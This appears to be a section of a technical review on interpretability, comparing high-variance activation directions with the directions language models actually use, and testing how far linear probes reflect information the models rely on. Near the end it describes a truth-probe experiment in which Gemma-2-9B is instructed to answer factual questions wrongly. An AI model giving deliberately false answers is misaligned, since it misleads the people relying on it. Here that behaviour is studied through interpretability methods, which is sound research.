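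If the high-variance directions held everything a model uses, the model should still work without the other directions. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested this on GPT-2 by projecting the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto their top principal components.

| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
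| all 768 | 100% | 47 |

Salfati works at a company that develops compression methods. Most of the evaluations used only 16 text samples, but an increase from 47 to 3,441 is far too large to be due to the choice of samples.

Massive activations explain much of why 95% of the variance matters so little. Most of that 95% comes from the first token, so nearly everything that distinguishes one ordinary token from another is in the remaining 5%.

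In an independent check, Delisle and Tan kept GPT-2's first component and the next 64. Together these hold about 98% of the variance, but they omit 54% of the variance outside the first component.

They also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a few learned directions, which can differ from token to token. One of these captured 99.6% of GPT-2's variance at a middle layer, and replacing the real activations with its output raised perplexity by only about 8%. Salfati's 256 components captured more variance but tripled the perplexity. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Salfati edited several blocks while the autoencoder replaced activations at one layer. Still, the percentage of variance kept is a poor guide to how much an edit harms the model's predictions.

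The truncation test shows that the top components are not sufficient for GPT-2 to predict text well. It does not show whether GPT-2 needs them, because Salfati always kept them. Delisle and Tan found that removing variation along the first component more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity, which suggests that the model does need that component.

Salfati makes a stronger claim, that high-variance directions are 96% uncorrelated with the ones that predict the output. In Mistral 7B, the top 128 principal components had a 4% overlap with 128 directions chosen by canonical correlation analysis. Two random sets of 128 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3%. Canonical correlation analysis was used here to find directions at one layer that correlate with the activations at the last layer. It corrects for variance much as a probe does, so it doesn't favour high-variance directions.

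Salfati also defines a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, and finds that sensitivity is roughly uniform across GPT-2's components. If the definition and the finding were both right, importance would be concentrated in the high-variance directions, the opposite of Salfati's conclusion. How sensitive later layers are to different directions needs a separate investigation.

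### High-variance directions with unequal effects

Some high-variance components do affect a model's answers strongly. In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) gave six models prompts with five worked examples, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new question. After they scaled every activation to the same length, 30 components accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance.

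For each component, they checked how well a linear formula could predict an answer token's coordinate from the coordinates of the question and of the separator between question and answer. They then made equally large edits to the last separator token in five layers of four of the models, along either the three best-fitting components or the three worst-fitting. On the country-capital task, Pythia-12B changed its answer in 100% of trials with edits along the best-fitting components and 25% with edits along the worst-fitting. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 72% and 0%.

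All six components were among the top 30 by variance, so variance could not have predicted this difference. The test is weaker evidence of what the components represent, because the best-fitting ones also separate questions, answers and separators from each other. The edit may simply have made the separator look like a different kind of token.

A network can also use a feature that explains little of the variance in its activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks to output both easy and hard features, and measured how much of the variance in their internal representations each feature explained. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up discussion, notes that networks trained on both tasks have internal representations that look very similar to those of networks trained only on the easy task. Such a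 comparison can therefore almost completely miss a hard feature that the network computes. The same paper stresses that the easy, conspicuous features also play a causal role.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the direction most relevant to a model's prediction lies about 84° to 86° from the main axes of variance. Random directions would also be nearly perpendicular to those axes, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

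Variance alone doesn't identify the direction of a concept or the directions a model uses. In Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues found a penalized probe direction that could shift the model's answers about people's birth years. The variance was 3.83 along this direction and 25,570 along the first principal component.

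## Which directions later layers respond to

The variance along a direction measures how far a projection will move the activations. The effect on the output also depends on how strongly the later layers respond to that movement, and a strong enough response can make up for a small variance.

### The first-order effect of a projection

Let f be the output of interest, such as the logit of "her" minus the logit of "his". (Logits are the scores that a model converts into token probabilities.) Let g be the gradient of f at the edited layer, so that g·v is the rate at which f rises as the activation moves along v. Projecting out v moves the activation by −((h − m)·v)v, so for a small edit the output changes by about

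Δf ≈ −((h − m)·v)(g·v).

The first factor is the distance between the activation's coordinate along v and that of the reference m. The second is the network's response to v. If m is the mean activation and g is about the same for every input, the average squared change in f is the variance along v times (g·v)². This matches Salfati's definition of importance as variance times sensitivity, if sensitivity means the squared response.

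Training fits a probe to neither factor. The probe never sees g, and its direction can have very little variance.

Two hypothetical networks both have the loud and quiet coordinates from earlier, with gaps of 6 and 0.6 between "she" and "he" sentences. They differ only in how their later layers respond to these coordinates.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Response to coordinates 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.05 and 5 |
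| Average difference in f between "she" and "he" | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Share removed by projecting out coordinate 1 | 91% | 9% |
| Share removed by projecting out the probe direction | 10% | about 100% |

The activations are the same in both networks, so the probe has the same direction and the same 99.9% accuracy in both, and you can't use it to tell the networks apart.

Training somewhat favours networks that resemble B. If these two coordinates were the only source of gender, network A would rank the right pronoun higher in about 86% of sentences and network B in 99.9%, because coordinate 2 is less noisy. But a real network may have other sources, such as an attention head in a later layer that can attend to "She". Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also discourages strong responses to quiet directions.

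Later layers respond more strongly to the unit vector along the gradient g than to any other direction, but the activations may hardly vary along it, so projecting it out may also have little effect. One of the experiments on the language model GPT-J used such a gradient direction.

### Where the approximation fails

The exact change in f depends on the average of g·v along the straight path from h to h′, rather than on its value at h. The two are nearly equal for a small edit but can be very different for a large one.

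A direction can be important even when the gradient along it is near zero. Attention heads, for example, convert scores into weights that add up to one. If there are two tokens and the first one's score is higher by 10, that token gets a weight of 0.99995. The weight has saturated, so a small change in the score hardly affects it. If an edit lowers the score difference from 10 to −10, the first-order formula predicts that the weight will fall by 0.001, but it actually falls from almost one to almost zero.

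The formula can also overestimate an effect. An attention score is a product of two vectors, a query computed from one token and a key computed from another. If the direction v contributes 10 to each, it contributes 10 × 10 = 100 to the score. Deleting v at both tokens removes 100, but the formula counts the two deletions separately and predicts a loss of 200.

### Layer normalization

An especially large failure to respond to a direction comes from the rescaling that most transformers apply before a layer reads the residual stream. Llama and Gemma models divide the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, so every layer reads a vector of roughly the same length. GPT-2 first subtracts the coordinates' average from each one. All of these models then multiply each coordinate by a learned constant.

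Write the activation as h = av + r, where r is at right angles to v. Ignoring the constants and the subtraction, a layer reads r divided by √(a² + ‖r‖²). If you set a to zero, the divisor shrinks to ‖r‖, and everything the layer reads from r grows by a factor of

√(a² + ‖r‖²) / ‖r‖.

Suppose r has length 100. Deleting a component of 10 makes the rest of the activation look 0.5% larger to the next layer, which is negligible. Deleting a component of 3,000, a realistic value for a massive activation, makes it look 30 times larger. (The first-order formula would predict a factor of two.)

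This happens whatever v represents. Information about sentence length, topic and grammar all reaches the next layer at 30 times its usual strength, and the model may fail at tasks that have nothing to do with v. A researcher seeing only the failure could easily conclude that v carries information the model needs. Projecting out a random direction won't reveal the problem, because a random direction accounts for only a small part of the activation. A better control is to delete v while keeping the divisor at its original value.

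Replacing the component with its overall mean does little to fix this. If 1.4% of tokens have a component of 3,000 and the others have none, the mean is 42. At the tokens with massive activations, the rest of the vector still looks about 28 times larger after the edit. This may partly explain why Delisle and Tan's edit with the overall mean harmed GPT-2 so much more than their edit with a separate mean for each position. However, their test does not separate the effect of the rescaling from that of losing the attention sink.

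For an ordinary concept direction, with a component much smaller than the rest of the activation, the rescaling is too small to matter.

### The averaged Jacobian

The gradient g describes one output on one input. To find directions that matter more generally, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average the response over many inputs. Their averaged Jacobian is the matrix

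J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t,

where h_t is the activation at the chosen layer and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. If you add a small vector v at one token, Jv is the average shift you should expect in the final activations from that token onwards.

A singular value decomposition of J finds perpendicular input directions and ranks them by gain, the length of Jv for a unit vector v. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) did this for layers 12 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers and 2,304-dimensional activations. At layer 12 the gains fall off rapidly, so a few directions account for most of the average response.

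They then projected the activations onto the 1,536 directions with the highest gain, two-thirds of the total. They compared the resulting prediction loss with the loss of the intact model and the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. The projection recovered 95% of the difference between those two losses at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20.

These percentages make the damage look small because they are measured against a model with a zeroed activation, which predicts very badly. If the intact loss were 2.5 and the zeroed loss 12.5, recovering 95% would still leave perplexity about 65% higher than the intact model's. Another test replaced the high-gain part with a sparse autoencoder's approximation and left the low-gain part exact, which recovered 99%. Approximating the high-gain part therefore did less damage than removing the low-gain part entirely.

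One reason is that J averages responses with their signs, so opposite responses cancel. If moving along v makes "her" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, v has no average gain even though the model responds to it in every context. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues also warn that a low-gain direction may matter in specific contexts or at intermediate layers.

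### Nearly uniform sensitivity in GPT-2

Salfati found that GPT-2 is about equally sensitive to all its principal components, which seems to contradict the rapidly falling gains in Gemma. Salfati added random noise along each component, with a standard deviation of 1% of the activation's length, and measured the change in the next token's log-probability, averaged over tokens.

The two results are compatible even if both models behave the same way. The singular value decomposition finds the directions with the most unequal gains, while Salfati tested directions chosen for their variance. If a 768-dimensional network has a gain of 10 along 77 perpendicular directions and zero along the other 691, a random direction will have a gain of about 3.2, with most falling between 2.9 and 3.4. Principal components unrelated to the high-gain directions would therefore look almost equally sensitive.

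The measurements also average different effects. J covers effects on the whole final activation, including at later tokens, whereas Salfati measured only the effect on the next token's probability. Salfati does not specify whether increases and decreases in log-probability cancel in the average. If they do, the first-order effect of the noise averages to zero along every direction, and the sensitivities would look similar just because of the averaging.

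Salfati's result suggests that GPT-2's high-variance components are not unusually sensitive per unit of movement. Even this conclusion is tentative, because the paper gives no figures for individual components, and I would not read the result as evidence that all directions matter equally.

### The small part of a concept vector that affects the answer

Gurnee and colleagues tested directly how much of a concept's direction affects the output. They multiplied the unembedding matrix, which converts final activations into logits, by J. This gives each token in the vocabulary a vector pointing in the direction that most raises its logit on average. They then approximated activations as non-negative combinations of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, such combinations never accounted for more than 10% of the activations' variance.

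In one experiment, researchers built a vector for each concept by taking the model's activations on "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. The part made of token vectors typically held only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's squared length. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another inside the network. With edits of equal size, swapping along the token-vector part put the new choice among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping along the remainder.

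The method partly guarantees that result because it selects vectors for their effect on output tokens. A second experiment is more convincing because the swapped concept is not the answer. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", the model first has to identify a spider. Swapping in "ant" should change the answer to "6". On 90 prompts of this kind, the researchers used mean-difference vectors for the unspoken concept. Token vectors made up 10% to 15% of the mean-difference vectors' squared length.

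| Swapped part | Answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The part made of token vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's token coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the token vectors at later points in the network. The result shows that most of a concept vector can have little influence on the answer. It does not show what a logistic probe's direction would do, because these concept vectors were computed from class averages, not by fitting a classifier.

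How later layers respond to a direction also depends on the task. When a model was given a passage in Spanish and asked to name a famous author in that language, swapping the token vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. With the same swap, the model still continued the passage in Spanish. A projection could likewise damage one behaviour that depends on a concept and leave another intact, so a researcher who tests only one may misjudge the direction.

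### Measuring a concept and intervening on it

At the last step of the network, the response to a direction can be calculated from the weights alone. Leaving normalization aside, the logit of token w is u_w·h, where u_w is that token's row of the unembedding matrix. The model's log-odds of "her" over "his" are therefore

(u_her − u_his)·h.

The vector u_her − u_his measures gender because its dot product with the activation shows which of the two pronouns the model gives a higher probability. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) distinguishes such a measuring direction from an intervention direction, which you add to the activation to change one concept without changing others.

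The vector for a clean intervention can differ from u_her − u_his because adding u_her − u_his also shifts every other contrast that is not at right angles to it. For instance, it might make French words more likely relative to English ones. A clean intervention needs a vector d for which (u_her − u_his)·d is positive and (u_roi − u_king)·d, the change in the French–English contrast, is zero.

Park, Choe and Veitch propose a different inner product to find such a vector. Let Σ_U be the average of u_w u_wᵀ over the vocabulary, which Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, call the unembedding covariance. The causal inner product of x and y is

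⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ_U⁻¹ y.

Under this inner product, the unembedding contrasts of concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, should be orthogonal. If they are, d = Σ_U⁻¹(u_her − u_his) is a clean intervention on gender. Its ordinary dot product with the language contrast equals the causal inner product of the gender and language contrasts, which is zero.

The formula for the causal inner product resembles the one for an unpenalized probe, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), but converts in the opposite direction. The probe formula turns a shift in mean activations into weights that measure the concept, while the causal inner product turns a measuring direction into a shift in activations. Σ is also the covariance of activations, whereas Σ_U is the covariance of the rows of the unembedding matrix.

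Acharya and colleagues tested whether the causal inner product helps transfer concept directions between languages, using 17 models and four language pairs. Alignment with the causal inner product beat ordinary alignment in 50.3% of cases. When they kept the eigenvalues of Σ_U but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones, the figure was 51.0%, so the original eigenvectors gave no detectable advantage. This is evidence against using the causal inner product for this kind of transfer, but it does not test whether independent concepts are orthogonal under it.

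### Concept directions in the tail of the unembedding matrix

The same researchers then computed directions for 27 concepts, such as male/female and country/capital, by averaging the differences between the final-layer activations of paired words. In most of the 17 models, these directions lay disproportionately along the low-variance eigenvectors of Σ_U.

This variance is taken over the unembedding vectors, so it measures how strongly the logits respond to a change along a direction, not how widely activations spread along it. If the final activation moves a distance ε along v, the logit of token w changes by ε(u_w·v), and the average squared change over the vocabulary is ε² v·Σ_U v. The tail therefore consists of directions that affect the logits weakly on average, though a direction in it could still strongly affect the logits of a few tokens.

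To measure the pattern, start with the eigenvector that has the most unembedding variance and add others in order until they contain half of the concept direction's squared length. On average, the eigenvectors needed for concept directions held 93% of the unembedding variance, compared with 76% for random directions. Three models did not follow the pattern:

| Model | Concept directions | Random directions |
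|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 92.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 62.0% | 73.6% |

Subtracting the activations of paired words cancels whatever the words share, which might artificially push the difference into the tail. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with logistic probes, using a second score that is more negative the further a direction lies in the tail. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe directions averaged −0.185, close to the −0.175 for random directions, while the mean differences scored −0.272. So the evidence that probe directions lie in the tail is much weaker than the evidence that mean differences do.

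Contrasts between unembedding rows, such as u_her − u_his, showed the opposite pattern in the four models tested. They lay more in the high-variance directions of Σ_U than contrasts between random pairs of tokens did. You would expect this kind of difference from the causal inner product, since multiplying a measuring direction by Σ_U⁻¹ shrinks its high-variance components and enlarges its low-variance ones.

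The paper proposes that models encode concepts away from the high-variance directions because those directions carry grammar. To test this, the researchers split each concept vector into its components along the top and bottom tenth of the eigenvectors, and added one or the other at four layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the high-variance component raised perplexity by 383% and the low-variance one by 223%. The high-variance component also did more damage in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, but not in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B. The researchers chose which edit strengths to report after seeing the results.

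They also trained probes to recognize parts of speech from the top or bottom tenth of the directions. Probes trained on the top tenth did better in six of eight models, but by at most 5.2 percentage points. The probes could clearly decode grammar from both tenths, so a strict division between grammar and concepts seems unlikely.

### What attention heads read

The unembedding matrix is only the last reader of the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extends the analysis to the attention heads. If a component writes to the stream through a matrix W and a later one reads through a matrix R, the strength of their connection is

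C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the two components' directions had no relation to each other, C² would average 1/d in a stream with d dimensions.

Trained heads are far from this baseline. For the connections through which one GPT-2 head can affect another's keys, 55% of head pairs were significantly above chance and 34% were significantly below it. Heads therefore respond to some of what earlier heads write and respond little to other parts. At initialization, only 2% to 3% of pairs deviated this far in either direction, so the selectivity comes from training.

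Wang also looked for directions that many heads share, using a method called reader-writer PCA. It takes every matrix X through which a head reads or writes, along with the embedding and unembedding matrices, scales each XXᵀ to the same total weight, and sums them. The leading eigenvectors of the sum are the directions with the strongest connections overall. From the top ten, Wang chose the two most strongly connected to token position relative to token identity and projected them out at every layer.

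Wang tested induction, the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed the current token when it appeared earlier. Wang gave the models 128 random tokens followed by the same tokens again, and measured how much better they predicted the second copy. Deleting the two directions removed 82% to 96% of this improvement in six models, while deleting random pairs of directions removed at most 3%.

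| Model | Induction lost: reader-writer PCA | Induction lost: activation PCA | Rise in text loss: reader-writer PCA | Rise in text loss: activation PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92.3% | 87.4% | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-2-medium | 82.5% | 88.5% | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| GPT-2-large | 81.8% | 86.6% | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 42.0% | 8.1 | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 78.0% | 9.7 | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 84.5% | 8.6 | 8.2 |

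The top two principal components of the activations damaged induction almost as much as the weight-based directions in most models, and slightly more in two of them. The weight-based directions had their clearest advantage in the GPT-2 models, where they harmed ordinary text prediction much less. In the Pythia models, the weight-based directions were not selective. A rise in loss of 9.7 multiplies perplexity by about 16,000, and a model that can no longer predict text will also fail to copy it. Rescaling by layer normalization may contribute to this damage, particularly in Pythia-6.9B, where the pair selected from the weights overlaps heavily with the top principal components.

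### The low-variance remainder

The unembedding vectors are the directions that affect the next token most directly. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, by Nelson Guda, examines the unembedding vector of the token a model is about to predict. The study covers 18 models and reports the angle between this vector and the main variance axes for the ten instruction-tuned models.

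The near-right angle between the predicted token's direction and the main variance axes is an average over layers. At the final layer, the angle fell to about 73° on questions with one-word answers and to 81° or 82° on more varied prompts. An angle of 73° corresponds to a cosine of 0.29, which is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. So the predicted token's direction overlaps with the main variance axes by the end of the network, at least on prompts where the possible answers account for much of the variation.

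Guda then divided the activations into the prediction direction, two small groups of high-variance directions, and a remainder with more than 99% of the dimensions but little variance along each one. Variance is measured across prompts, at each prompt's last token. The table shows the effect of editing the activations once, about an eighth of the way through the network. KL divergence measures how far the edit moves the next-token probabilities.

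| Edit | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Scramble the remainder, keeping its length | 2.8 |
| Halve the remainder | 0.047 |
| Rotate the highest-variance group, about four directions | 0.052 |

The remaining directions clearly matter as a group. But the high-variance directions each had far more effect on average, since four of them had as much effect as halving thousands of the others.

Guda concludes from the first two rows that the remainder's direction matters more than its length. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Scrambling moves the remainder by about 1.4 times its length, while halving moves it by 0.5 times its length. For small edits, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so the sizes of the edits alone could account for a factor of about eight in the sixtyfold difference. Layer normalization probably accounts for some of the rest, because halving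 most of an activation is close to shrinking the whole vector, which the next normalization undoes.

Guda later found a part of the remainder that models need to produce coherent text. He identified the directions in which the remainder changes most from one generated token to the next, usually 64 of them, and rotated the activations within those directions at every step. The output became incoherent or degenerate in 92.3% of cases. Rotating a random group of 12 directions had this effect in about 2% of cases, although a fair control would have used 64. Activations vary little along the directions Guda identified when compared across the last tokens of different prompts, but vary widely across the successive tokens of a single text.

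## Information a probe can read and the model does not use

Training changes a language model's weights to improve its predictions, so information that neither helps nor harms those predictions can stay in the activations indefinitely. A probe can find this information even if no later layer uses it. Such information gets into the activations in several ways, which require different tests.

### Details carried along from the input

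The residual stream starts as the token's embedding, the vector the model looks up for that token. Unless some layer cancels the embedding, a probe can still identify the word many layers later, along with any property that follows from the word alone. "She" is a pronoun in almost every sentence, so a probe for parts of speech can label it correctly even if the model doesn't use grammar at all.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks and the selectivity score, and measured the extent of this in ELMo, an early recurrent language model. The control task assigned each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence.

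| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe with a hidden layer learned the arbitrary labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Layer 2 has slightly lower accuracy than layer 1 but clearly higher selectivity, which is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because word identity is easier to read from layer 1.

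They treated accuracy on random labels as a measure of how much the probe itself can memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially on a network with random weights, so it also depends on how easily the probe can read the words from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the task itself because giving each word one fixed label makes pure memorization the best strategy, whereas real words can be ambiguous.

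Selectivity is still a standard baseline, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as one. But even a perfectly selective probe could read information that no later layer uses.

A simpler check is to measure how well the word alone predicts the label. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Pythia-410M to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The probe reached 93% accuracy, but a baseline that used only the last word before the verb reached 84.7%, and always guessing the more common answer gave 66.9%. A single word was therefore enough to get about two-thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing.

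### Properties the task did not need

A stricter test is to train a network on data in which a property cannot help, and then probe for that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so the networks could not use tense to tell right answers from wrong ones. They compared these networks with others trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The table gives the probe accuracies for one of the designs, where guessing would give 50%.

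| Property | Pretrained word vectors: ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors: property constant | Random word vectors: ordinary data | Random word vectors: property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making the property useless for the task hardly changed the probes' accuracy. Most of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had been pretrained on an earlier task. But the probes still did better than chance when the word vectors started out random.

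In an artificial version of the experiment, Ravichander and colleagues had networks decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, although less accurately in narrower networks. Wide networks can evidently retain information that the task doesn't require.

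The networks were small and dated from before transformers became standard, and the probes had a hidden layer, so the exact figures don't carry over to linear probes on language models. The test is also hard to apply to a general language model, because almost any property of a text helps to predict some word in it.

### Information for other tokens

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the word after "keys" is "to", which tells us little about whether the subject is plural. The verb comes four words after "keys". An activation at "keys" may therefore hold "plural" mainly so that an attention head can copy it when the model predicts the verb.

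If a researcher deletes the plural direction at "keys" and looks only at the next token, the information will seem unused. To find out whether the model uses it later, the researcher has to let the model continue and check whether the verb is still plural. The researcher also has to test other tasks, because one edit can affect some and not others. In the previous section, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer to a question about a language without changing the language in which it continued a text.

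### Information from earlier in training

A property may also have been more useful to the model earlier in training. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues followed 12 linguistic concepts through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. At each checkpoint they trained a probe and measured how much of the prediction loss gradient lay in the space spanned by the probe's weights.

If that space has k dimensions out of d, and contains a share π of the gradient's squared length, they compute

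log₂(π / (k/d)).

This value is zero for a typical random space of the same size. Concept Energy is the real probe's value minus the value for a control-task probe. A Concept Energy of 1 means that, relative to random spaces, the real probe's directions capture twice as much of the gradient as the control probe's.

For six of the seven grammatical and semantic concepts in Pythia-1B, Concept Energy peaked early, mostly between steps 64 and 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and then declined, while the probes generally stayed accurate. Concept Energy remained positive, so the loss was still sensitive to those directions.

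Word frequency can be compared more directly with behaviour. Early in training, a language model predicts words roughly in proportion to how common they are. Pythia-410M was closest to this at step 256 and Pythia-1B at step 128, and both then moved away from it. Word frequency remained highly decodable throughout. In Pythia-1B, however, its Concept Energy rose again later, which suggests that frequency may still contribute to more complicated predictions.

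The first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. But the point at which half the total Concept Energy had accumulated came before that rise for only four concepts in each model. The researchers warn that Concept Energy describes gradients and is not evidence that a model uses a concept.

### Features that go together

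A probe may find a feature that the model uses for something other than the concept the probe was trained to detect. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trained a probe on Gemma-2-2B to distinguish questions that require several reasoning steps from those that require one fact. When they traced what produced the probe's score, they found a feature that responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual". It contributed to the score on 71 of the reasoning prompts and on none of the others.

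The probe can partly separate the two sets by their wording. The model may well need the comparison to answer the question, without needing to represent "this requires reasoning".

Researchers can detect this by testing the probe on examples where the two features disagree, such as one-fact questions phrased as comparisons. If the probe classifies these as reasoning questions, it was reading the phrasing.

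### The XOR question

Probes can predict some labels that a model has no plausible use for. Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, took statements about cities and their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He found that a probe on LLaMA-2-13B could predict whether a statement either started with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. A label like this, which is true when exactly one of two properties is true, is called their exclusive or (XOR).

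Marks expected the probe to fail, for a geometric reason. Let h₁₀ be the average activation when only the first property holds, h₁₁ when both hold, and so on. If each property simply adds its own vector, then

h₁₁ + h₀₀ = h₁₀ + h₀₁.

Any linear probe's scores obey the same equation, so it can't give high scores to both h₁₀ and h₀₁ and low scores to both h₁₁ and h₀₀. At best it gets three of the four cases right, or 75%. But *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) reports that the probes were almost perfect, even for a pair as arbitrary as "contains 'true'" and "contains 'banana'".

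Marks first checked whether a large network mixes its inputs so thoroughly that XORs appear by chance. He shuffled the model's weights and repeated the test. A probe could still find "Alice" and "not", but did no better than the 75% baseline on their XOR, so training had helped make the XOR readable in the original model.

The replies suggested ways XORs could appear as a by-product. In one, an attention head that helps write both properties has to divide its attention between them, so it writes the first slightly differently when the second is present. Then h₁₁ + h₀₀ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ is no longer zero. A probe can read the XOR from any consistent difference, as long as the noise along it is small. Fabien Roger found that XORs became decodable in networks with random weights only when the input contained many redundant copies of the same information. Another reply suggested that early layers compute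 many combinations in advance because later layers might use some of them.

XORs are not always linearly decodable. In another model, one commenter's probes reached no more than 75% accuracy on the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Another commenter found that probe accuracy on Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, later showed how a single layer can make XORs readable without training on them. He trained a small network so that its output could report, for any two of 100 inputs, whether both were on. Each hidden unit ended up with a weight of about 0.1 or −0.25 on each input, apparently at random. For any two inputs, the units therefore fall into four groups. Leaving out the effect of the other inputs, their activations are:

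| Inputs on | Both weights 0.1 (A) | 0.1 and −0.25 (B) | −0.25 and 0.1 (C) | Both weights −0.25 (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination (B + C − 2D)/0.15 equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, which is the XOR. Other combinations give every other logical function of the two inputs. The weights for the XOR are more than twice as large overall as those for a single input, so when both fit the labels, a penalty on the probe's weights will favour the single input.

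An XOR of two features can change the direction of a probe trained to find only one of them. Suppose someone trains a truth probe only on statements without "not". In that dataset, "true" and "true XOR negated" have the same labels, so if the network has a direction for each, the probe will use both. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally easy to read, the probe direction lies 45° from each. Projecting it out removes the difference between true and false in plain statements. In negated statements, the contributions from the two directions cancel along the probe direction, so projecting it out leaves the difference intact.

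In practice the XOR part is probably smaller. Marks found "Alice" and "not" among the top three principal components, while their XOR became visible only in the sixth or later. His truth probes transferred from "Alice" statements to "Bob" statements, but less well from plain statements to negated ones. Testing a probe on data that varies a feature held constant in training can catch the problem.

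### A truth probe split into features

This explains how unused information can get into the activations, but not how much of a given probe's score comes from it. *Decodability is Not Causality* addresses this question with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation as a sum of terms fᵢdᵢ. The dᵢ are thousands of fixed directions, and the fᵢ are their strengths, most of which are zero. Researchers call each direction with its strength a feature, and can delete a feature by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation.

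The experiment used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and a set-up from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), in which the model judges factual statements under instructions to answer wrongly. The probe direction, taken from layer 20, distinguished true from false statements almost perfectly. The researchers got it by regressing the activations on the labels, which makes it closer to a mean difference than to the weights of a classifier. They rejected a logistic probe because the features with the largest weights depended on the regularization penalty. The top 30 features with no penalty and the top 30 with a strong one had an overlap of only 0.07, measured as shared features divided by all features in either list.

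They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features once by how closely each feature's direction dᵢ aligned with the probe direction, and again by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 features in the probe's top 100 were outside the gradient's top 100.

Deleting 16 shared features changed 13% of the model's answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. The same number of features from the probe's list alone changed 6%, and random features changed 1%. A second set of runs compared more ways of choosing 16 features:

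| Deleted | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

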